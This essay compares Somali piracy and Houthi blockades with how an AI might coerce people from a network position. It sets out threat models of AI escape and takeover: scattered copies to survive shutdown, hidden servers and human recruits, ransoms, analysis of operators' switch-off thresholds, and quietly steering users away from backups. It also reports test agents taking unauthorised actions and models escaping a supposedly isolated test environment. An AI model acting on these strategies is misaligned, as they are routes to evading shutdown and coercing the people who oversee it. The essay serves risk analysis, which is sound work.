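### For Iran or for themselves

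The timing of the embargo suggests Iranian influence. Iran had been pressing the Houthis to close the Bab el-Mandeb if the United States kept attacking Iranian power plants, according to MarineLink's *Houthis Announce Naval Blocked on Saudi Arabia* (2026). A full closure would have cut the world's oil supply by 7%, on top of the 10% already lost in the Gulf. Some analysts saw the embargo as an Iranian tactic to gain leverage while mediators carried proposals between Tehran and Washington.

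But the Houthis did less than Iran wanted, and later. Closing a second strait, Bab el-Mandeb, would have helped Iran most in March, just after it shut Hormuz. The Houthis fired at Israel that month but waited until 20 July to declare an embargo, a week after the strike on their own airport. Even then they did not close the strait. Two Chinese supertankers carrying four million barrels of Saudi oil were heading towards it on 23 July, two days after other tankers turned back.

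The peace terms also suggest that the Houthis are not acting mainly as Iran's instrument. The terms cover Yemen's airports, oil and salaries, and in the published versions they neither ask for anything on Iran's behalf nor mention Gaza. A group acting mainly for Iran would be unlikely to offer to stop attacking Saudi Arabia while the United States was still at war with Iran, unless Iran had approved the offer. Iran may have approved it, since its state broadcaster reported the terms favourably and an unanswered offer does Iran no harm.

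The best explanation is that Iran supplied weapons, money and encouragement for a fight that the Houthis had their own reasons to start. Iran can probably make that fight larger or make it start sooner. Iran is less likely to be able to end the fight, because a settlement with the United States would not open Sanaa airport or get Yemen's public employees paid.

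## What armed force did, and what could replace it

The pirates and the Houthis relied on armed men for everything they obtained, from ransoms to a truce with the United States. These men did several jobs, some of which needed weapons more than others. An AI with no soldiers or weapons of its own would have to do the same jobs by other means. It could disrupt computer systems, control a system that others depend on, run copies of itself in many places, pay or persuade people, or work with a state or group that already has an armed force.

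| Task | How the Somali pirates did it | How the Houthis did it |
|---|---|---|
| Making a threat believable | Held crews at gunpoint where owners could not reach them | Hit enough ships that owners and insurers expected more attacks |
| Holding a captured asset | Anchored the ship near a friendly shore with a militia on guard | Held the *Galaxy Leader*'s crew for 14 months, but usually captured nothing |
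| Defending the base | Relied on local protectors to keep rivals away | Used their own army and hid their launchers inland |
| Collecting and keeping the proceeds | Took cash on board and shared it out under agreed rules | Taxed trade at home and demanded political concessions abroad |
| Keeping order among members | Fined men who broke the rules, and left disputes to clan elders | Gave orders through a government and an army |

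### Making a threat believable

People believe a threat more readily once they have seen the attacker carry out a similar one. Shipping has already suffered large, damaging disruptions in which nobody fired a shot, but the people behind most of them gained very little.

#### NotPetya at Maersk

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software into companies around the world, including A.P. Moller-Maersk, the Danish owner of the world's biggest container line. Maersk contained the malware the next day, according to Insurance Journal's *NotPetya Cyber Attack Cost World's Biggest Container Shipping Line up to $300M* (2017). To do so, it had to shut down systems at its container line, port terminals and freight-forwarding business.

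The attack did not stop any of Maersk's ships (SiliconANGLE, *Shipping giant Maesrk says NotPetya attack cost it up to $300M*), but the company could not accept new orders, and cargo piled up at ports (Fortune, *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks*, 2017). Recovery took until 9 July, and Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million (iTnews, *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million*, 2017). The iTnews title gives the upper figure in Australian dollars.

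Victims could not recover their files by paying the ransom shown on their screens, although early reports called the attack extortion. The United States and Britain later blamed the Russian military, whose main target was probably Ukraine. Maersk had nobody to negotiate with and lost more in two weeks than Somali pirates collected in their best year, but there is no sign that the attackers gained a concession from anyone.

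Attackers can use software to extort money without violence if they have something to sell, such as renewed access to the systems they locked. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, to shut its pipeline for about six days. The company paid the attackers about $4.4 million, slightly less than the average pirate ransom in 2011.

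#### Interference with ships' navigation

Ships find their position from satellite signals such as GPS. Jamming drowns out these signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. A ship that receives a false position broadcasts it to other ships through its transponder. In May 2026, tracking data placed about 120 ships in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently travelling at nearly 50 knots, according to Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026).

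In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is for ships' positions to be spoofed. They searched the position broadcasts of more than 367,000 vessels, from late November 2024 to early February 2025, for places where many ships seemed to make impossible movements at the same time. They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which showed strong evidence of spoofing. The pattern matched regional conflicts and economic sanctions.

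Interference with satellite navigation can cause accidents. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025, and the tracking company Pole Star Global blamed false satellite signals (Schuler, 2025, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*). The shipping line MSC had not publicly confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Eleven days after the accident, EUNAVFOR Aspides (2025) advised ships in that part of the Red Sea to consider finding their position without electronics. A trained crew can do this with just a chart, a compass and visible landmarks, though it is harder in crowded waters.

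The Strait of Hormuz allows a rough comparison between jamming alone and jamming combined with attacks. In June 2025, jamming affected about 1,600 vessels in the region over one weekend. After Israel and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, traffic returned to nearly normal even though the jamming remained intense, according to The Maritime Executive (2025).

In March 2026, interference affected more than 1,100 ships in 24 hours, and traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) links the stoppage to the interference. But Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that Iran had also announced it was closing the strait, missiles and drones had damaged at least five tankers, and major insurers were cancelling war cover. Ships had kept sailing through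 heavy jamming the year before, so the attacks probably did more to stop them than the interference did.

Nobody seems to have won a concession through GPS interference alone. Port Technology's *GPS jamming disrupts hundreds of vessels in Strait of Hormuz* reports suspicions that Iran was using jamming as a bargaining chip. The United States did let Iran manage the strait for a time in June 2026, but only after Iran had closed it by force. Often jamming comes with no demand because it serves another purpose. In the 2026 war, according to Lloyd's List, both sides used it to protect themselves from drones or to support their own attacks. An AI that wanted to interfere with navigation would also need control of radio transmitters, since software cannot jam a signal by itself.

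#### What AI models have done in tests

An AI would be more likely to threaten computer networks, and AI models have improved very quickly at breaking into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI.

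In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

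The test conditions helped the models in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with them (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The network ran automatic protection software, but no human or AI defender responded to alarms. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection, and that a set-up mistake let the models reach inner systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services.

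AISI thought the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human guiding them. Zero Energy may also have been harder to attack than many real companies because it had none of their old, half-forgotten equipment.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the "elite" class. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

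OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both models. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, without step-by-step human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. Neither criterion requires the model to keep control of a target afterwards.

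#### Why a cyber threat is harder to prove

A missile crew that sinks one ship can use the same kind of missile against the next, but an attacker who proves it can break into a network may show the defender what to repair. Each demonstration then makes the next attack harder, unless the attacker finds new weaknesses as fast as defenders fix old ones.

Cheap attempts make this easier. The $30,000 that paid for a serious pirate expedition would buy nearly 180 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, though a run against a real, defended company could cost far more. Real attackers may not need new weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

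An AI would also have to show that it had caused the disruption. Nobody mistakes a missile strike for a technical fault, but a computer failure looks much the same whether an attack or a bad update caused it. But investigators would learn what to look for from a believable claim of responsibility.

Software can probably threaten a company's income as effectively as the pirates' rifles did. It frightens a crew less, because they can keep sailing when the booking system fails. A cyberattack on a hospital or a power grid could endanger lives, so it would differ much less from armed force.

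### Holding a captured system

A shipowner can't replace a captured crew, but a company can rebuild its computers. The longer it has been rebuilding, the less it needs the attacker. Suppose the victim loses *c* a day while its systems are down. It needs *R* days to rebuild them alone, or *A* days if it pays for help from the attacker. If it has already been rebuilding for *k* days, the most it should pay is

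*c*(*R* − *k* − *A*)

Maersk lost roughly $20 million a day for 12 days. If its attackers had been able to restore everything within four days of payment, their help would have been worth up to $160 million on the first day, $40 million after six days of rebuilding, and nothing after eight. Somali pirates could refuse a low offer and wait for months, but an attacker holding a computer system has to settle quickly.

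The attacker must also keep the defenders out while it bargains, as pirates must hold a ship while they negotiate a ransom. Zero Energy did not test this. Its models only had to recover an administrator's credentials, which is comparable to boarding the ship. Nobody tried to remove them, and there was no company that could refuse their demands.

Earlier experiments suggest that AI defenders greatly reduce attackers' success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on simulated networks without defenders, depending on the network, and 0% to 55% of the time when AI defenders were present. On one network, a small defending model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a leading model took about two hours, but the small model still failed to defend the network properly. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI attackers left warning signs when they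 faced defences, and that their results varied greatly from run to run.

Both studies used models from before autumn 2026, and the newest ones would probably do better against the same defenders. Real organisations may also defend themselves less well than the AI defenders in an experiment. David Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that a defender who shuts down the wrong system harms their own organisation.

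Stolen data is easier to hold than a ship, because the attacker can keep a copy anywhere. But it is harder to sell back, because nobody can verify that a thief has deleted every copy, while a shipowner can see that pirates have left. In 2024 UnitedHealth paid a ransomware gang $22 million after an attack on its subsidiary Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments. The gang's partner, who had carried out the attack, complained that the gang's leaders had kept the money. A second group then demanded another payment for the same data.

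An AI might not have to capture anything if people had already put it in charge of a system they could not run without it. Its control would then be more like a government's legal power over a payments network than a pirate's hold on a ship. Such dependence increases *R* in the formula. A port whose staff can still schedule ships by hand may recover in a day, but one that has dismissed those staff may need months to hire and train replacements. Software alone holds an asset less securely than an armed guard does. Control of a system that others need could be as strong as an armed guard's hold, but only while they have no working backup.

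### Defending a base

The pirates and the Houthis needed sanctuary on land, while an AI needs computers, electricity and a network connection, which somebody else usually owns. If an owner discovers the AI, they can switch the machines off without fighting anyone.

AISI gave test agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Some of the agents then took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers. They contained the incident within about an hour, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*.

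By comparison, pirates held the *Honour 25* for five months before Puntland's police stormed it. But AISI controlled the systems it ran the test on. It would have taken far longer to find copies on computers belonging to hundreds of other organisations in several countries.

An AI's closest equivalent to the Houthis' hidden launchers is copies of itself running in many places. If the authorities had a 90% chance of finding and stopping each copy, and those chances were independent, at least one of 20 copies would survive 88% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses and many may run on computers owned by the same few cloud companies. One security update or government order could therefore stop many copies at once.

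A surviving copy may also be unable to do much. The leading models need a lot of specialised hardware, and heavy use of it is easier to notice. Models that anyone can download make hiding easier because their developers cannot shut them off. AISI found that in cyber tests these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap. That finding covers models up to February 2026, so it does not show how soon downloadable models will match the large advances that came later.

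Hostages protected pirates against raids, and people's dependence on an AI could protect it in a similar way. If switching off an AI would also cut off a city's electricity, the AI's operators would hesitate to do it. They could remove much of that protection by keeping a backup and practising how to use it.

Scattered copies may help an AI survive better than territory would, since an army cannot occupy every place they are stored, but they are worse for keeping a large operation going. The Houthis could repair a workshop after an air strike because they still controlled the land, while an AI that lost its data centre would need somebody to give it access to another.

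### Collecting and keeping the proceeds

Pirates needed armed men to receive a cash ransom safely. An AI could take payment in cryptocurrency from anywhere, without aircraft to deliver the money, machines to count it or guards to protect it.

Keeping the ransom is harder, because cryptocurrency payments usually leave a public record and the companies that change them into ordinary money can freeze an account. About a month after Colonial Pipeline paid hackers 75 bitcoins, American authorities recovered nearly 64 of them. Authorities never recovered most of the cash that Somali pirates brought ashore.

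An AI also cannot legally own a bank account or a building. To spend a large sum, it would often have to rely on a person or company who could keep the money. Somali financiers had relatives, merchants and clan elders to help them enforce debts. An AI could withhold future payments from a partner who cheated it, but that will not deter one who has already taken enough to retire. An AI could therefore collect a ransom more easily by digital payment than pirates could by parachute drop, but without reliable human partners it would have more trouble keeping the money.

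The threat behind a political concession has to last as long as the concession, because a government that opens an airport under threat can close it again later. The Houthis can keep missiles in storage for years. An AI that relies on access to a computer network could lose that access after a routine security update, and would then have to break in again before anyone noticed that it could no longer carry out its threat.

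### Keeping order among members

Copies of an AI do not fall asleep on watch, and they would have no reason to argue over shares of a ransom unless somebody had given them separate goals. Keeping order within the group looks like the task where an AI has the clearest advantage over an armed group.

The advantage depends on the copies behaving alike, and they do not always do so. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 runs it examined after the July incident, according to CIR Magazine. The runs involved several models, which may explain some of the difference. But the people who designed the test still failed to keep every agent within its limits. An AI directing hundreds of agents could have the same trouble, and a single agent that attacked the wrong target could ruin a negotiation or reveal where the others were running.

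Copies of an AI can also fail together, because defenders who learned how to deceive one copy could probably deceive many others. Human commanders differ more from one another, so a trick that works on one may not work on the next.

An AI that hired people to use force would face many of the pirates' problems. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse storing aid and equipment for Ukraine. They were acting for Russia's Wagner Group, which had dealt with their ringleader through a messaging app, so an organiser can buy violence from a distance. But British police caught the men, and a court sentenced the ringleader to 17 years in prison.

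An AI could recruit in the same way, perhaps without its recruits knowing that they were working for one. It could pay in stages and give each person only a small part of the job. But people who know little about the job make mistakes that a better-informed partner would avoid. The AI would also have no militia to send after a recruit who went to the police.

Criminals can fall out when nobody enforces their agreements. In the Change Healthcare case, the partner who complained of being cheated had nobody like a Somali clan elder to settle the dispute. An AI would keep order among its copies more easily than a pirate leader could among his men, but it would have less control over anyone it hired.

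### Working with an allied state or armed group

The strongest substitute for an army would be an alliance with a state or militia that already has armed fighters. It could do all five tasks for an AI, including guarding a data centre, holding prisoners, receiving money and punishing deserters. In return, the AI could offer intelligence, attacks on an enemy's computers, or help with weapons design.

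An alliance with a state would also make the AI dependent on that state. The Houthis could take Iranian weapons and still pursue their own aims, because they had their own territory. An AI running in its ally's data centre has no such independence, because the ally controls the electricity and can copy the model, alter it or switch it off.

An AI could try to protect itself by providing a service that its ally would lose if it broke their bargain. Similarly, a Somali protector who took a pirate group's ship would have lost the group's future payments. The AI's approach works only if its service is hard to replace. A state that can download or buy a similar model has little reason to shelter one that makes demands.

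## Whether the cases show that an AI could coerce from a network position

An AI without an ally would have to rely on its place in a network, by running something that other people need and being able to disrupt or withhold it. The argument that this could give it leverage, as a coast beside a shipping lane did for the pirates and the Houthis, has five premises:

1. Leverage from a position does not require recognition.
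2. AI systems are coming to occupy positions that others cannot cheaply route around.
3. An AI could disrupt or withhold a service without armed force.
4. It could survive the response.
5. It could turn disruption into lasting gains.

The argument needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be only about one in three. But Carlsmith (2022) warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the conclusion of a similar chain of premises may be true even if some of them are false, because there may be another way to reach it.

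The best-known writers on the danger from AI do not base their arguments on pirates or the Houthis, so they could be right even if that comparison fails. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares an AI takeover with a revolution, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares advanced AI with a species of unusually clever chimpanzee.

### Payment, veto and domination

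An AI could use its position to pursue quite different aims. It could extract payment from someone who needs the service, veto a policy by making a government drop or reverse a decision, or dominate all its rivals so that nobody could stop it from doing what it wanted.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the lead required depends on the opposition, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than threatening destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from every future attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a similar definition for a country with powerful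 AI, which would have to get its way across "all levers of power" and stay in that position indefinitely. It is deeply uncertain whether that is technically possible, but the fear of it could still alarm other governments.

| Outcome | What an AI would need | Closest maritime case |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting payment | A victim who loses more by refusing than by paying | Somali ransoms, 2005–2012 |
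| Vetoing a policy | A government that can grant the demand, and a threat that lasts as long as the concession | The Yemeni bank measures cancelled in July 2024 |
| Dominating all rivals | Enough power to defeat every opponent together and stay ahead | None |

The cases are good evidence that a group at a chokepoint can extract payment, weaker evidence that it can exercise a veto, and no evidence that it can dominate. The pirates and the Houthis bargained because they could not take what they wanted, whereas a group dominating through a decisive strategic advantage would not need to bargain. The Houthis cost Egypt most of its canal revenue without gaining any control over Egypt, and after twelve years of war they have not conquered all of Yemen.

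### Leverage without recognition

The Somali and Houthi cases support this premise more strongly than they support the others, because shipowners gave in to both groups even though neither had any legal right to threaten them.

But the Houthis have an army, courts, taxes and almost everything else a government needs except recognition. An AI would have no army, courts or taxes, so their success does not show what it could do. It also has no legal personality, so it could not sign a contract or become a party to a truce. Governments could make it a crime to pay an AI, just as American law already makes it a crime to give the Houthis material support.

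This objection is weaker when the demand is for money. The pirates had no government either, and London law firms still arranged for aircraft to drop their ransoms. An AI that wanted money could probably get it from a victim who was willing to pay quietly. A political concession is harder to hide. Saudi Arabia kept insisting that the Houthis negotiate with Yemen's recognised government, even while Houthi missiles were hitting Saudi ports. An AI could try to get round a refusal to negotiate with it by acting through a company or state with legal standing, but it could then make only the demands its partner was willing to put forward.

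### Positions that others cannot cheaply avoid

In June 2026 many businesses lost access to two AI models they had come to depend on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and companies that had built them into their daily work had to stop mid-task. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

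Woodward and Rogoyski describe the order as the closing of a chokepoint, and the comparison with a strait is fair. But the American government closed it, using export law, and the models played no part in the decision. The government held the leverage, as Egypt does with the Suez Canal.

Research on chokepoints in AI is mostly about the power of organisations. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) represents the industry as a network of organisations, with links showing who depends on whom. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how governments restrict exports of advanced processors and how companies decide which customers to supply. An AI would itself control a chokepoint only if the people in charge of a system could no longer run it without the AI, or could no longer overrule the AI.

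Competition between suppliers makes that less likely. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry that builds on Farrell and Newman, argues that nobody holds a chokepoint over something users can get through several channels. Several companies sell leading AI models, and anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models without the developer's permission. One of these open-weight models, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, got about halfway through a simulated cyberattack that the best American models nearly finished.

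However, switching can be hard even when there are many suppliers. Replacing even a chip may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, and whoever controls the chip also has more power the longer it takes to build new capacity. Human workers may also stop being an alternative to an AI, which would leave only other AIs as substitutes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms and workers stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over.

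A second AI would be enough protection against a single model that misbehaved. It would help much less if the two models shared a flaw or acted together, just as buyers of Gulf oil gained little in 2026 from having several sellers who relied on the same strait. So far, losing a leading model at short notice is expensive, but there is little sign that most users would be unable to replace it. After the June order, users began looking for other suppliers.

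### Disrupting or withholding a service

Somali pirates and the Houthis both used weapons, so their cases are weak evidence that an AI could coerce anyone from a network position without armed force. The *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal without weapons, but this gave nobody leverage. Ransomware is better evidence, since criminals have used software alone to obtain payments as large as a pirate ransom.

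An AI that already ran a service could withhold it without breaking in. For example, an AI that scheduled ships at a port could stop scheduling them.

But an owner can treat an AI that refuses to work as a faulty product, and retrain it, replace it or restore an earlier version without discussing its demands. Workers on strike have more protection, because an employer cannot return them to an earlier state in which they were willing to work.

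A refusal would be harder to ignore if every copy of the AI stopped at once and the owner had nothing to fall back on. Competition might lead owners to become that dependent. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than people, which would design vaccines or win elections for anyone who rewarded them properly. Many people would see the danger, but those who refused to use the chimpanzees would lose to those who did. Carlsmith expects similar pressure to use AI systems that have proved useful in tests. But good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what a system will do later, partly because a system seeking more influence would have a reason to behave well until it was in use.

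An AI inside a service might also be better than the Houthis at selective passage. The Houthis attacked some ships because of outdated ownership records, while a system that handles a bank's payments has access to the customers' details. But sorting users may still be difficult. After the June order, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in time, even though it ran the models itself, so it had to shut out everyone.

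There is no well-documented case of an AI refusing to work in order to win a concession from a company or government, though AI systems have caused disruption in other ways. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the live systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, from a test environment that OpenAI had believed to be isolated. Many news reports described the models as having gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski disagree, because OpenAI had told the models to find complex paths through a computer system and had not reliably enforced any limits. Even if the models did go rogue, they were not bargaining with anyone.

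### Surviving the response

An AI runs on hardware that its opponents own and can switch off. The maritime cases strengthen this objection to the idea that an AI could coerce from a network position, because both groups needed sanctuary on land. The Houthis survived years of bombing because they ruled territory and did not depend on their enemies for electricity.

#### Keeping AI systems from gaining power

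The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep this kind of control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely but distinguish capability from power. Many researchers worry that a capable AI will inevitably become powerful, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from becoming that powerful.

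Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers should stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, critical parts should have spares, and people should be able to reverse what it does. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power, such as a data centre's electricity supply, lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

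They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, though research could help settle the question. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. A more practical worry is that companies may not take the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor list. Spare capacity is one of them, yet many of the businesses that lost access in June 2026 evidently had none ready.

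#### Karnofsky's hidden headquarters

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that people should not take much comfort in "ultimately" being able to unplug the servers. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes for the sake of argument that AIs around the world want to do this and work together, and asks whether they could.

Karnofsky does not think AIs would have to be cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagines an AI with roughly human abilities that takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or run 300 million copies for about a year.

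To avoid being switched off, the AIs could recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them. They could also deceive a company into thinking they were doing its work. From a safe headquarters, they could then earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons.

Running 300 million copies of the AI would take about as much computing power as training it, and that much would be hard to hide. Karnofsky replies that a modest amount of safe property could be enough to start with. He expects people to hesitate to attack the AI's headquarters once the AI has human allies and enough destructive power, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

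This headquarters would be a sanctuary, much like those the pirates and the Houthis had. Karnofsky's scenario describes how an AI might acquire such a sanctuary, along with weapons, so it does not really answer the objection that the Houthis survived because they ruled land. An AI that succeeded would no longer lack an armed force.

An AI's weakest point early on would be the people it relied on. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But helping the AI may be in an ally's interest. Somali clan leaders sheltered pirates for a share of the ransom, and an AI that paid well might find partners too.

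#### When switching off costs too much

Carlsmith is less confident than Karnofsky that AIs would win. He lists what they would need, including computing power, money, secrecy and human labour, and notes that people would use other AI systems to defend themselves. A laboratory could easily shut down a system it caught opening a Bitcoin wallet, but removing one that had copied itself to an unknown number of computers would be much harder and, in an extreme case, might require shutting down the internet. In May 2022 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10%.

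Even an AI that people can easily switch off may be expensive to lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but hesitate to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Suppose an operator thinks there is a chance *p* that an AI is misusing its position, and that it will do harm *H* if it is and stays on. Switching it off costs *c* a day for the *R* days that it takes to manage without it. The operator should switch it off when

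*pH* > *cR*

If the outage would cost $10 million a day for 30 days and the possible harm is $1 billion, the operator should act only if the chance of misuse is above 30%. With a backup that is ready in three days, the threshold falls to 3%.

The formula also shows a difficulty for an AI that wants to coerce someone. While the AI hides what it is doing, *p* stays low and the operator leaves it on. But any demand gives the operator a reason to investigate. Once the operator is sure that the AI is responsible, *p* is 100%, and even a 30-day outage is better than $1 billion of harm. The AI could make the demand anonymously, as ransomware gangs do, but the victim would then start checking its own systems.

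The pirates and the Houthis could make their demands openly because their enemies already knew roughly where they were and still could not easily stop them. An AI would be in that position only if it had copies that people could not reach, or if switching it off would do more damage than it was threatening. Carlsmith suggests that people might then end up sharing power with it, perhaps by confining it to a limited area. The American truce with the Houthis was such a compromise, since it ended attacks between the two sides without disarming the Houthis. Carlsmith doubts that sharing power with an AI in this way would be stable, because the AI would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power.

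### Turning disruption into lasting gains

An operator who would lose $300 million by switching off an AI might well pay it $50 million to keep working. But the AI would have gained only money, and the operator would have a strong reason to stop depending on it.

The maritime evidence is weakest on whether an AI could coerce from a network position. Ransoms never gave the Somali pirates control over trade or over a government. The Houthis did win a political concession in 2024, but their much larger campaign in 2026 has not won them another.

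#### How threats drive users away

Repeated disruption also leads people to build alternatives. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski report that this possibility was enough to make Europe fund its own satellite system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars, and many of the countries that paid for Galileo were American allies. Woodward and Rogoyski expect users of AI to react in the same way, and to leave faster if the coercion is repeated.

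A user can pay the first few demands while it builds an alternative, then refuse the rest. Let *K* be the cost of the alternative and *d* the size of each demand. If the user expects *n* demands in total, and *m* of them will come before the alternative is ready, it should start building when

(*n* − *m*)*d* > *K*

Suppose the alternative costs $100 million, each demand is for $50 million, and only one demand will arrive before the alternative is ready. The user should build it if they expect more than three demands in total. If ten demands will arrive before the alternative is ready, the user should build it only if they expect more than twelve. An AI could therefore collect far more from users of a service that takes years to replace than from users of one that takes weeks.

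Some alternatives do take years to build. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, did not offer its first services until December 2016. An AI might also be able to slow the search for a replacement. *Hosting is not capturing* points out that whoever controls a hub has a reason to resist when its users look for other suppliers. The Houthis could not stop a shipowner from going round Africa, but an AI that advised a company on buying software could quietly recommend against a backup supplier.

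Still, an AI that makes repeated threats gives its victims a reason to leave, and it would probably gain more lasting influence by being useful. The Suez Canal, which shippers choose to rely on, earned about 25 times as much in 2023 as the highest estimate of the total ransoms Somali pirates collected between 2005 and 2012.

#### Influence that people give away

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently without any AI making a threat or planning to seize power. In their view, economies and governments mostly serve people, partly because they need human work. Workers spend their wages as consumers, and states that depend on taxing those wages have a reason to keep workers satisfied. If AI does most of the work, economies and governments have less reason to serve people. For example, a state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less need to represent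 its citizens.

The process would be hard to stop because each step could make sense to the person taking it. A company that insisted on close human supervision might lose business to one that let AI decide. Companies that grew rich this way could then influence governments and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. People might become wealthier for a time while losing influence over how the economy worked.

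*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that governments will not resist commercial pressure for long enough. The June 2026 order is some evidence against the second assumption, since the American government cut off customers of one of the country's leading companies at short notice. But the order kept foreign users from the more widely used model for less than three weeks and did not require anyone to rely less on AI.

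The maritime cases cannot settle this disagreement, because shipowners never chose to give the pirates or the Houthis any authority over their ships. Gradual disempowerment also does not depend on the third and fourth premises, because an AI that nobody wants to switch off does not need to withhold a service or survive an attack.

It does depend on people being unable to take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping human expertise and backup systems.
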